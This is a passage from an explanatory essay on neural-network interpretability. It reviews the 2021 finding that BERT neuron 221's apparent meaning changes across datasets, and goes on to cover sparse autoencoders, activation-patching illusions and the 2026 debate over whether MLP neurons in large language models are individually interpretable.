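However, a similar excess could arise in two other ways. First, the four datasets aren't independent, since two of them use text from Wikipedia. If those two always gave the same result, there would in effect be only three datasets, and about 1.9% of pairs would pass all four by chance. They surely don't agree perfectly, but partial agreement would still raise the expected rate. Second, some pairs may be more likely to pass in every dataset for reasons unrelated to meaning. Common words, for instance, have less noisy counts than rare ones. If half of the pairs had a 44% chance of passing in each dataset and the other half had a 9% chance, about 1.9% would again pass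 all four by chance.

BERT uses the same weights for all text, and some properties, such as whether a sentence is a question, matter in many kinds of writing, so it would still be surprising if no direction had a global meaning. But the word-frequency test is only modest evidence that such directions exist, and better evidence that most trends in one dataset don't carry over to all the others. The test also misses concepts that don't depend on a particular word, such as a character handling an object, which a novelist can describe in thousands of ways.

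### Testing on several datasets

The paper's main advice is to test any proposed meaning on more than one dataset. This takes little effort, and it would have immediately shown that the song-related description of neuron 221 did not hold across datasets.

Recent work on sparse autoencoders supports the advice, though the results need careful interpretation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which one language model describes each feature that an autoencoder has found, and another scores the description. They used two collections of general text, one from Wikipedia and one of computer code. In the smaller of the two models they studied, the average score on the steadiest of their four measures stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the collections, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. The reliability of a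 feature's score across collections was only 0.15 in the smaller model and 0.41 in the larger one, where 1 would mean that all the variation comes from stable differences between features.

Reliability was also poor, at 0.18 and 0.07, when the team drew a new random sample of examples from the same collection. A changed score on new text may therefore be due to noise, or, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, the feature may really be specific to one kind of text. A good control is to split one dataset in two and check that the proposed meaning holds in both halves. If it doesn't, a failure on a second dataset is weak evidence of a difference between the datasets.

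Shi and colleagues note that trying other collections of text can rule out a description that fits only one of them, but it doesn't show whether the model causally uses the direction. Testing that requires an intervention, even when the meaning holds in every dataset.

The 2021 experiment is also narrow, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one model and one vector per sentence, the CLS vector from the final layer, which is an unusually poor summary of a sentence. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared several kinds of sentence vector by checking whether sentences that people had rated as similar also had similar vectors. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, BERT's CLS vector without fine-tuning scored 29, the average of all the tokens' hidden states scored 55, and the average of GloVe vectors, an older type of word vector that ignores context, scored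 61. Some of the confusion about neuron 221 may therefore come from using the CLS vector, and coordinates of other hidden states might be easier to interpret.

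## Does the warning hold for other neurons, directions and models?

One would expect the illusion if BERT stores concepts as directions that don't line up with its coordinates. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, interprets the 2021 result this way in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024). He argues that the top sentences for a coordinate show whichever concepts lie closest to it. Datasets contain different mixes of concepts, so the top sentences from each dataset show a different one.

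### Concepts that don't line up with coordinates

Suppose BERT builds a hidden state h by adding up concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength of that concept in the sentence. The score on a direction d is then

h · d = a₁(v₁ · d) + a₂(v₂ · d) + a₃(v₃ · d) + …

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths. Say that neuron 221 has a dot product of 0.12 with the direction for song meanings, 0.11 with the one for opening dates and 0.10 with the one for handling objects. Quora has plenty of questions about songs, so they come top there. Wikipedia passages rarely ask what a song means but often begin with a date, so dates come top instead. In novels, which have few of either, characters handling objects come top.

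The same reasoning applies to random directions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of around 0.04, but with 10,000 concepts, the closest one to any given direction would have a dot product of about 0.14 with it. A coordinate is no more likely than a random direction to lie near a concept. This fits the 2021 finding that annotators saw patterns about equally often for coordinates and random directions.

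If each coordinate had its own concept, coordinates should have been more consistent across datasets. Neuron 221, for example, would have a dot product of 1 with its own concept's direction and 0 with the others, so its top sentences would show that concept in every dataset that contained it.

Nanda connects the result with superposition, but the illusion can occur without it. A model with exactly 768 concepts in perpendicular directions would produce the same illusion if those directions were at an angle to the coordinate axes. The 2021 result is therefore some evidence that BERT's concepts don't line up with its coordinates, but hardly any evidence about how many concepts BERT represents.

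Nanda's other suggestion does depend on superposition. Two concepts that share a direction interfere with each other only when both are present, so training should favour sharing between concepts that rarely occur together, such as scenes from novels and questions about songs. If BERT does this, a neuron should appear to represent different concepts in different datasets more often than it would by chance. The 2021 figures can't show whether this happens.

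Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the way sentences cluster in BERT's space. Their account is compatible with Nanda's, since sentences that share a concept should lie near each other. But if Nanda is right, there should also be a direction, not aligned with any single coordinate, that tracks song meanings in every dataset. The clustering account doesn't require such a direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

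Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes in a hidden state h, or some other set of internal values, and tries to reproduce it from a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to minimise

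‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The squared length penalises errors in the copy, the sum penalises using many numbers at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Many features seem to make sense to people, although nothing in the formula rewards this. For example, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models, and when they turned it up, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

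Researchers don't test most features that way. They usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most, the method that failed for neuron 221. This method can also make features seem interpretable when the model has learned nothing, since sparse autoencoders find such features even in transformers with random weights.

One possible reason is that text already has the structure an autoencoder looks for, and a random network largely preserves it. A transformer with random weights still starts by giving every "bark" the same token vector, so an autoencoder could find a "bark" feature in the network's activations. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but we can't tell how many from an average interpretability score.

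Researchers can test whether the patterns depend on the model's training by fitting the same kind of autoencoder to a copy of the model with random weights and comparing the scores. The 2021 control instead used random directions in a trained BERT, which test whether a chosen direction is special within a model.

### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can mislead researchers too. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", and copies some internal values from one run into the other. If copying values from the Ruth run makes the model answer "baseball" for Jordan, those values seem to represent the sport. A variant called distributed alignment search copies only the part of the values that lies in one subspace, and searches automatically for a subspace where this changes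 the answer.

Makelov and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, that this search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Such a direction can combine two parts:

- A disconnected part varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it.
- A dormant part would affect the answer if it changed, but in normal use it never does.

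For a toy version, suppose the internal values are (1, 0) for Jordan and (−1, 0) for Ruth. Later layers ignore the first number. They would respond to a negative second number by favouring baseball, but it is always 0, and the model gets the sport from somewhere else. Now patch from Ruth to Jordan along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

(1, 0) + [(−2, 0) · v] v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The two runs differ by the vector (−2, 0). The patch changed the second number to −1, so the model leans towards baseball, which makes v look like the direction for a player's sport. Patching either number alone would not have changed the model's output, because later layers don't use the first number, and the second is the same in both runs.

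Nanda says that both parts are easy to find in real models and that the illusion is more common inside layers than in the residual stream, the running hidden state to which each layer adds its output. The shape of an MLP block helps explain why. Each block in BERT-base reduces 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the block's output.

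Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of distributed alignment search, published a reply in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The reply is a good reason not to reject an explanation just because its direction splits into these two parts. But the toy example is still valid, so changing a model's answer by patching a direction isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. Patching the parts separately helps, as does checking whether the patched values ever occur in ordinary runs.

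### The 2026 case for reading MLP neurons

Researchers also moved away from neurons in models other than BERT. Anthropic (2023), introducing its work with sparse autoencoders, said that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". In that study, the median MLP neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic argue for going back to neurons. They list the 2021 result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, because it showed that explanations changed with the dataset.

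They look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector w, multiplied by its activation. In many current models, the activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron can therefore add a positive multiple of either w or −w. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles.

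One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about a password cracker and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name, and a researcher who looked only at the inputs could easily conclude that the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

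Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Changing a fact usually takes many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, the tool for reading the outputs. It estimates which concepts a vector represents from the average effect of small changes at many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they describe an improved version. The figure also covers only concepts a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron could still add a mixture in which one concept matters in one context and another matters elsewhere.

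In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict their behavior. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. In the range where neurons fire strongly, simulating them from their descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching them off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

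The broadest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of that paper. It estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

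Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and added related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to test, because a generous enough observer can connect almost any two meanings. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on what counts as one meaning and on how many weak activations the person examining the neuron includes, and calls it only a rough guide.

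### How strong is the new evidence?

The 95% figure is weak evidence that a description is precise, because even a description that is far too broad might do well when the comparison is random text. Also, if a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron. A better test of precision would include passages on closely related subjects.

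Random directions are another important comparison because they did as well as neurons in 2021. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute. But the 95% headline score is relative to random text, and the 73% score is relative to the most damage that a simulation could repair. If descriptions of random mixtures of MLP neurons predicted activity equally well, a high score would show that the agents are good at describing directions, but would give no reason to prefer neurons.

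Experiments that change the model give stronger evidence that neurons are useful units. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword searches.

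The most detailed objection so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). It measured how many neurons per token 23 models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading neurons one at a time is therefore far from enough to understand what a large model does with a token, though these results don't show that any one neuron is hard to read.

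Another of the group's findings is closer to the 2021 problem. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many expert blocks, so the neurons in each expert process only some of the tokens. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received, but almost as selective on groups of tokens produced by an ordinary clustering method. Much of the selectivity therefore came from sorting the text beforehand. It isn't clear whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

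*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that other researchers object to the conclusions people have drawn. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

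In earlier work that Nanda describes, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found single MLP neurons that detect French text, but they also found that combinations of many neurons, each of which has several meanings, represent compound words such as "social security". Anthropic researchers once designed a new type of MLP neuron that seemed to represent one concept at a time, then found a lot of superposition hidden elsewhere in the model.

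### Do the 2021 and 2026 results conflict?

They mostly don't, because they concern different parts of different models and rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Work | What it studied | Model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Coordinates of the final CLS hidden state | BERT-base | Themes in top-ten lists from four datasets |
| Shone and Dunlap | What MLP neurons add to the residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the "John" example | Readings of neurons' outputs, checked by interventions |
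| Tigges and colleagues | MLP neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Predictions from descriptions, and removal of activations |
| Cammarata | Poles of MLP neurons | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits |

One explanation could account for both sets of results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. The residual stream has to carry information between all the layers in a limited number of dimensions, so it needs more compression. Compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, neuron 221 should be confusing and MLP neurons should be fairly clear. This is still a conjecture, and the "social security" result counts against a strict version of it.

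The 2026 work weakens the case of researchers who cited the 2021 paper as a reason to abandon MLP neurons, because the 2021 result is about a different kind of unit. But the best argument from 2026, that a neuron with puzzling inputs may have a consistent output, is hard to apply to neuron 221, because the original BERT uses the final CLS vector only to predict whether one passage follows another.

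But the paper's warning about method still holds, and none of the main figures from 2026 comes from repeating its test. The 95% accuracy was measured against random text, the 1% concerns what neurons add, and the 90% is an estimate from audits. A large, varied collection of text makes it less likely that a description fits only one kind of writing, but the strongest examples may still all come from a single source. If computer code activates a neuron most strongly, code could fill the whole list of examples and hide what the neuron does in novels.

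Repeating the test on MLP neurons would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe each neuron using only one collection of text, such as Wikipedia, and then use the description to predict the neuron's activity in novels, code and chat transcripts. They could do the same for random mixtures of neurons, and test all the descriptions on a second sample of Wikipedia to measure how much accuracy falls from noise alone. If the descriptions of single neurons stayed accurate across the collections and those of the mixtures didn't, that would be good evidence that the illusion doesn't affect MLP neurons.
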